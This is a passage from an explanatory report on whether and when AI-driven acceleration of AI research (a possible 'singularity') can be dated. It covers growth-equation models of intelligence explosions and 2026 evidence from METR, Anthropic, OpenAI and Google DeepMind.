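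A reply in The New Atlantis objected that if people can debate whether the singularity has happened, it isn't the one its believers hope for: "The unrecognized eschaton [end of the world] is no eschaton at all." That may be true of what believers hope for, but they could be wrong about how obvious the event would be.

Vinge's definition is a bigger problem for Shalizi because it requires a superhuman intellect, and Shalizi himself wrote that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because societies eventually learned to govern each disruption through new norms and institutions. By these standards industrialisation wasn't a singularity, although it had many of the effects that people now expect from AI.

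### If machine thinking has no sharp boundary

Suppose historians agreed to date the singularity to the time when most thinking on Earth became computational cognition, or thinking done by machines. They would still face a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap.
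3. So no number of grains makes a heap.

The same reasoning seems to work for AI. In 1900 nearly all thinking was human. One more day of progress never turns a world of mostly human thinking into one of mostly machine thinking, so there can be no first day of the new era. The idea of a singularity is vague enough for this argument because, as Sanders notes, it has no agreed measurable threshold.

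But if this argument worked, machines could never do most of the thinking, however many days passed, just as no amount of sand could ever be a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, believe that a vague word has a precise boundary which nobody can know. On their view there would be a first day, but no historian could identify it. Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, count a vague statement as true only if it is true for every reasonable way of making it precise. They would accept that there was a first day, because every reasonable boundary gives one, but not that it was, say, 3 March 2031, because another reasonable boundary would give a different day.

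On either view the range of possible dates can be narrow. No exact moment separates evening from night, but people can agree that it was light at noon and dark at midnight. For AI, faster growth makes the range narrower. Suppose the amount of human thinking stays constant while machine thinking doubles every year, and that some historians date the transition to when machines do 40 percent of all thinking, while others date it to when they do 60 percent. Between those points machine thinking grows from two thirds of the human amount to one and a half times the human amount, which takes about 14 months. If machine thinking doubled only every ten years, the historians' dates would be nearly 12 years apart.

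The change could still be possible to date even if people disagreed much more about the threshold. Machine thinking has to grow 81-fold to go from 10 percent of all thinking to 90 percent, which takes a little over six years if it doubles every year. Fast exponential growth crosses different thresholds close together in time, even though, as Kelly showed, it has no "knee".

Historians would also have to agree on what to measure. Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain ranged from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that hundredfold difference shifts the date by about ten years. Disagreement about which kinds of thinking matter could produce a much wider range of dates. Riemer and Peter argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks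 and fails at others that any child can do. A historian who judged by arithmetic would date the change to the twentieth century, while one who judged by the ability to decide which questions to study might conclude that it hasn't happened yet.

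## Does each round of improvement speed up the next?

Historians would agree most closely on a date for the transition if growth in machine thinking kept accelerating. AI progress can accelerate like this only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists compare the two with a short equation, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

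### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe research by people:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

It is a simpler version of the one Whitfill and Wu used, with labour, L, as the only input and 1 − β in place of φ. For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of the same computing power, and δ is a constant that measures how productive the researchers are. The exponent λ again allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about one and a half times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

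Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. With β at 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves when A quadruples. Jones suggested that technology still grew exponentially because the number of researchers was also growing exponentially.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the laboratory has a fixed amount of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

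dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ C^λ doesn't change, we can call it k. If p stands for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k A^p

The percentage growth rate is now k A^(p−1). Each time A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ and β are equal, these effects cancel, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, p is below 1 and growth slows down, although A keeps rising. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. An explosion in this model therefore requires p, or equivalently λ/β, to be above 1.

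The ratio λ/β is useful because researchers can estimate it from past data. It is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Some papers use the letter r for p, and others use it for λ/β. Both p and λ/β equal 1 at the threshold, but they usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 but p is 1.1. Halving λ and β to 0.3 and 0.25 leaves the ratio at 1.2 but lowers p to 1.05, and growth accelerates half as strongly.

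*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (August 2026), points out that this model describes an explosion in labour, in which the laboratory gets more and more AI researchers but they never get any cleverer. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The model may also be too generous, because it assumes that every gain in efficiency carries over in full to research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates an AI system from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. If a laboratory kept the same improver, its systems could get better at their tasks year after year without getting any better at finding the next improvement.

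### Three forecasts that start out alike

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows fast enough to double in a year. Here is what happens next for three values of p.

| Years from the start | A if p = 0.9 | A if p = 1.0 | A if p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 3.66 | 4.00 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 194 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 14 | 882 | 16,384 | About 2 million billion |

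The formula reaches infinity after 14.4 years if p is 1.1, while growth slows from the first day if p is 0.9. Yet after one year, A is within 3 percent of its value under exponential growth in both cases, and nobody can measure the efficiency of AI software that accurately. After ten years, A is about 700 times as large in the explosive case as in the slowing one.

Five years of good data would probably be enough to tell these cases apart if p stayed constant. But the timetable depends on k. If automation made research ten times faster from the start, the changes the table shows over five years would happen in six months, and the explosive formula would reach infinity after about 17 months. A laboratory might then have only a few months of data before it had to decide what to do.

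### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency were immediately used in research. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one, and Ord argues that the usual models leave out this generation time.

The time each round takes makes a large difference to the mathematics. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, continuous growth reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a full year and adds A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after the sixth round A is over ten trillion. A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, because only finitely many year-long rounds fit into any finite period.

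The doubling time can be misleading here. The fifth round of this example still takes a year, but A doubles almost eleven times during it. The average doubling time is therefore only about a month, and will keep shrinking towards zero.

Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is unusual in the continuous model. It happens if dA/dt = A log A, for instance, which could be the right formula if A were the number of AI researchers and each one learned a little from all the others. This kind of growth would still be an intelligence explosion, and Ord argues that we should expect it by default once the model includes generation time.

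A mathematical singularity is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. They do in Solomonoff's model, where each round takes half as long as the last. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require computing speed to double each round. The table compares three rates of improvement, assuming the first round takes two years.

| Speed of generation n compared with the first | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 100 rounds | Time for a million rounds | Time for infinitely many rounds |
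|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(n−1), as in Solomonoff's model | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| n² | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| n | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | 28.8 years | Infinite |

Ord turns this into a theorem. When growth happens in rounds, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many steps.
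- The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite amount. This is the boundlessness condition, and even shrinking gains can meet it, as long as they don't shrink too fast.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose round n lasts 1/n of a year and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are colossal, but there is no singularity because the rounds don't shrink quickly enough. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, then A reaches infinity in a finite time.

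However, A takes about 101 years to become infinite, and for the first few decades it rises by little more than one a year. The growth that never becomes infinite is a much greater concern for the next decade. Whether a model has a mathematical singularity is a poor guide to how fast it predicts the world will change.

### Retraining and the phases of an explosion

The steps that improve AI take very different amounts of time. Ord says an AI agent could take seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Better methods for training a new model take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. Redesigning the scaffold is unlikely to cause runaway improvement by itself, because the model will soon run out of useful changes unless it improves too.

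Training is the loop that matters most for a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered it in their 2025 Forethought paper on the subject. If each generation of AI finds ways to train the next one faster, the time between generations keeps falling, but a laboratory can't use the same saving both to shorten training and to improve the model. Suppose a model takes three months to train and its successor will need half as much computing power for the same result. The laboratory can train an equally good model in six weeks or use the full three months to train a better one. If it always wants better models, the rounds get shorter much more slowly than the software improves.

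Retraining therefore slows an explosion but does not necessarily prevent it. Eth and Davidson did not assume that training time could keep shrinking forever, and Ord expects it to reach some minimum.

A minimum time for each round of improvement would divide an explosion into phases. Suppose each round makes A 50 percent larger, the first round takes a year, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the last. If this continued indefinitely, A would reach infinity after exactly ten years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that limit after about nine years, when A is about 17,000 times its starting value. Growth is then exponential, at about 130-fold a year, until the possible improvements begin to run out.

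Ord thinks it plausible that human research first produces steady exponential growth, which then speeds up as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter, before settling at a much faster exponential rate. Eventually growth levels off, possibly far below any limit on intelligence itself, because silicon chips, neural networks and training data have limits of their own. In the example, growth rises from 50 percent a year to 130-fold a year without a jump, and somebody who knew how long each round took could date both the start and the end of the acceleration. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report those times.

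### What early measurements can and cannot settle

Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year but never reach infinity, so the growth would not be hyperbolic, even though it looks that way at the start.

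Ord shows more generally that, without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. In the continuous model, the time left before a singularity is the sum of the times needed for every future gain, from today's level upwards without end, and measurements so far cover only the bottom of that range. Even if p has been 1.1 in every test, it could fall below 1 at the next level. A new method could also raise p if it has been 0.9.

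The returns still count as evidence. Ord thinks we should consider an explosion more likely if they are above the threshold and less likely if they are below it. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling, and at how far the generation time could shrink.

The choice of scale is also a problem, as it was with chess ratings, because two people who use different scales can disagree about whether progress is accelerating. They should still agree about whether there is a singularity, because if A reaches infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

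Even that agreement fails for some measures. Engineers often record how long a machine runs before it makes a mistake. An AI system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right makes an average of one mistake per hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right makes one per thousand. If it reaches 100 percent, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, though the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, whose first mathematical description contained a singularity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

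METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces one of the most popular measures of AI progress, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas.

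### How many researchers can work at once?

The growth equation also assumes that λ is constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, and a big enough team could make progress as fast as anyone liked. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

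Trammell, the head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at the same time. The limit rises with better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once. If the limit rises at least as fast as the research effort, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the research effort but faster than the technology improves, there is a slower explosion. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

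AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since each new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But copies share biases too, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

We can learn little about this limit from past data, because human research teams have never grown fast enough to test it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he doesn't think past growth rates are enough to show this or predict when it would happen.

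### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate λ/β by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort grew. For computer chips, the eighteenfold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014 is about four doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, a ratio far above the threshold of one.

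The figures for software are much closer to one. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 1.4 for image recognition, which has some of the best data, and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, for the moment when AI has automated all AI research. Progress would soon slow down again at the bottom of this range and accelerate sharply at the top.

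Their model also included an initial speed-up from automation and a limit on how far software can improve. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting more than ten years into the same period. So even the people best known for taking a software explosion seriously thought its most extreme forms were unlikely.

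Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. The chance is about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and about 80 percent for producing more chips alone. Producing more chips is thus the most likely way to sustain acceleration, but it is also the slowest because it requires new factories. Together, the estimates suggest that accelerating progress is likely at some point, but that an explosion within months is much less certain.

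*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines loops like these in one model. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, so better software can help design chips, and better chips can help improve software. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which forms another loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

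In their simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, which leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The six years are best read as a warning that growth could become very fast. Ord argues that growth would have to stop following the curve before the six years are up, because designing and producing chips can't become almost instantaneous.

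### Why one estimate is five to ten times lower

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the fall in solar power prices years before most people noticed it, reaches a very different answer. Naam (2026) says in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

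To compare this with the other estimates, we can express the strength of the loop as a single number, like the k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If a laboratory doubles its research effort, the number is how many further doublings of effort follow from the better AI that results. At a strength of one, the loop just sustains itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of about 0.1 to 0.2, at which all the later rounds together add between 11 and 25 percent to the original gain before the process dies out.

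With full automation and labour as the only input, the strength of the loop is λ/β, so Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, six to twelve times Naam's figure. Much of that difference could come from decisions about what to count.

In a hypothetical laboratory, software efficiency doubles every year, research staff doubles every 14 months, and computing power for experiments doubles every six months. The table shows three ways to calculate the strength of the laboratory's feedback loop.

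| What the calculation assumes | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Research effort is labour alone, and AI can do all the work | 1.17 |
| Labour and computing power contribute equally to research effort, and AI can do all the labour | 0.35 |
| The same, but doubling the efficiency of AI adds only half a doubling of labour | 0.18 |

If only labour counts as research effort, effort grows more slowly than efficiency, and the returns to research look good. If computing power counts too, the feedback is weaker for two reasons. First, the laboratory's past progress took much more effort than a count of its staff would show, which lowers the estimated returns to 0.7. Second, with a fixed stock of chips, doubling AI labour now adds only half a doubling of total effort, which halves the strength of the feedback. Partial automation halves it again. All three figures are for the same laboratory with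 the same record of progress.

Several of Naam's arguments are of this kind. He stresses that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that they may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. He also argues that impressive gains on AI tests bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, so doubling a test score would yield much less than twice the useful labour.

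Part of the disagreement is about timing. Naam's figure describes the loop now, while people still do some of the research, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI does all of it. Both figures could be right if automation makes the loop much stronger. In the invented laboratory, though, going from partial to full automation only doubles the strength to 0.35, which is still too weak. Naam also doubts, on current evidence, that full automation would be enough.

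The comparison therefore depends most on the role of computing power, for which Whitfill and Wu found two incompatible answers. The higher estimates are more plausible if AI researchers can make do with small experiments. Otherwise, something closer to Naam's figure is more plausible, at least until the supply of chips grows.

Naam says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he asks for better data. The most useful figure would be how much more research a laboratory completes when its AI gets twice as good but it has the same number of chips.

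## Has AI research begun to speed itself up, and since when?

The laboratories hold the data that Naam asks for, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released some of this data. To conclude from it that AI research has begun to speed itself up, we need to know whether and when progress shows a break, and whether AI caused it. Larger budgets or good ideas from people could also cause a break. AI could also be doing a lot of the research without any break, if its help only makes up for new ideas getting harder to find.

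### Was there a break?

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no pay from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

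The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval allows for noise in the scores, but not for METR's choice of how to analyse them. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1, which is hardly a break, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

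Readers also cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work.

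The scores may also contain a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and suspects that AECI jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models above its Opus family, and then rose somewhat faster than before. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. METR argues against a jump without a change in slope, so both accounts include a change in slope. Any jump would be small. When Mythos was new, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it fitted about six months of progress on Anthropic's index into two. A four-month lead would have been far too small to count as a jump in AI Impacts' study of ships and bridges.

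On 22 November, OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, before later stages teach it to reason and carry out tasks. Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in the hope that laboratories would agree on shared safety standards.

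Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The model gets the first three words and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50 percent, the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At 25 percent, the loss is 1.39. The model's overall loss is the average over all the words in the test, or strictly all the tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text.

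OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 percent a year at the old rate and grows by about 17 percent a year at the new one. At the new rate, all the progress from 2022 to February 2026 would take about half a year.

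The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and the chart may not allow for this. The change could distort the earlier slope, but it came too early to produce a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

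A harder problem is that neither of the benchmark indexes, ECI and METR's own MCI, shows a matching break in early 2026. METR used the MCI in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. They suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra tokens, such as the long chains of reasoning they write before answering. Benchmark scores can benefit from both abilities, whereas pretraining loss measures only prediction.

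Suppose better reasoning added 13 points to a company's score in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, while in 2026 reasoning adds 5 and pretraining adds 10. Pretraining contributes five times as much in 2026, but the score rises by 15 points in both years. METR offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

There is good evidence that a model can become much more capable with little change in its loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said on 4 December that large-scale reinforcement learning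 had brought big gains in capability but almost no change in loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is therefore no reason to think that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

Kaplan (2026) also published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks this loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the levels directly.

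Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation.

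A trend break at Anthropic therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI's pretraining has clearly changed pace. The evidence that the whole field sped up in late 2025 or early 2026 is much weaker.

### When did it begin?

Several measures had already begun to rise faster in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the highest ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. This later acceleration is visible in the scores of public models, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal index.

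METR's time horizon for AI models also began growing faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the benchmark's 2026 update, says that the horizon had been growing about threefold a year and now grows about tenfold, so it doubles in less than four months instead of seven or eight. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, followed a single linear trend throughout. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

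The latest of these possible dates for research itself comes from a test of how well AI chooses experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test describes which experiments to run, the same separate coding agent always runs them on a single chip, and the model interprets the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. A model that needs 10 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 20 hours has a multiplier of 2.

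Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But scores that ignore chip time and measure only the quality of the final results show no such break, doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

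Both findings can be right because results improve slowly towards the end of an experiment. Suppose the expert has 95 percent of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to get the rest. A model that is always about 5 percent ahead of the expert will reach the expert's final score after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A slightly better researcher can therefore save a lot of chip time. That would help a laboratory that is short of chips, but it is not evidence that AI has begun to make much better discoveries.

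Anthropic reports that its programmers' code output per person was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed more steeply in 2026 when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality.

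| Measure | Date of the break | Size of the change | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scores on ECI | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times as fast | Reasoning training, without much help from AI |
| METR's time horizon | 2024 | From about 3-fold to 10-fold growth a year | Reasoning training |
| Code per person at Anthropic | 2025, then again in 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Longer or less useful code |
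| Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast, or 1.4 with all developers | Reasoning training that arrived late, or a larger model |
| TasteVal, use of chip time | December 2025 | Doubling time down from 14 months to 3 | Small gains in results save a lot of chip time |
| TasteVal, final results | None | Doubling every 14.6 months throughout | |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast, or 4 to 10 with other fits | Delayed research and unused computing power |
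| Anthropic's pretraining loss | 2026 | Faster, but less clearly so | |
| Google DeepMind's index | None | | |

The dates in the table run from mid-2024 to early 2026, partly because they are based on different measures. People would expect AI to help with writing code before it helped with designing experiments. Dating the loop by code output puts its start in 2025, while OpenAI's loss alone would suggest February 2026.

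The date also depends on how large a speed-up must be to count. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below twofold. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

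In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So the people with the best data could not tell whether an important threshold had been crossed. This is modest evidence for claim (a), that people inside the transition do not notice it. However, they did know they were close, and the disagreement covers months, not decades.

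### Did AI cause it?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is more confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training has not grown fast enough to explain the change.

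nostalgebraist suspects that the real cause was reasoning training. When OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, nobody gave the credit to coding agents, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress then roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI's help had produced a new acceleration on top of the earlier one, we might expect the best scores in the industry to have sped up twice and to be rising about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once and by a similar amount. Large-scale reasoning training may simply have reached Anthropic later.

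This explains why ECI doesn't bend again in early 2026, and it fits Google DeepMind's steady index. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025 and the training would have had to reach full scale only months later. METR also saw evidence that isn't public, and still gave AI most of the credit.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them don't settle whether AI research has sped up. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had increased their output fourfold. But in an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers had little experience with the tools, which have improved a great deal since, but the experiment shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster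 or slower.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues reject, started from code output instead. He assumed that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, a researcher's total output then rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Treating code and other work as closer substitutes or as closer complements hardly changes the result.

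Research also needs computing power, which AI's coding doesn't supply. Kwa used a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall pace of research is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes research 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace through labour alone, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

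The same formulas give a rough history when applied to the earlier quarters for which Kwa has figures. AI often writes longer code than people do for the same job, so the last column divides code output by 1.83, Kwa's central estimate from an experiment in early 2025. He describes the estimate as sketchy.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Overall pace of research | Overall pace, allowing for longer code |
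|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

By mid-2026 these figures are close to METR's estimate of AI's contribution. But at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's scores were already on their faster trend, AI's help with coding would have made research only 10 to 30 percent faster. The effect on that quarter's models was probably even smaller, because better research takes months to reach a finished model. Something else must have caused most of the original break, and reasoning training is a good candidate.

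If METR is right about the present, AI's contribution then grew while the original cause faded. That would be a slightly awkward coincidence, because Anthropic's scores have risen at about the same rate since the break, as far as the sparse data show. The calculation covers only coding, so if AI also helped plan experiments or read results, its contribution was larger in every quarter. It would be smaller if researchers now produce a lot of code they once would have considered not worth writing. For example, Kwa's colleagues have had AI build web pages to follow their own experiments.

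There is a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's pretraining loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, and OpenAI then applied all of it together, using computing power that had built up in the meantime.

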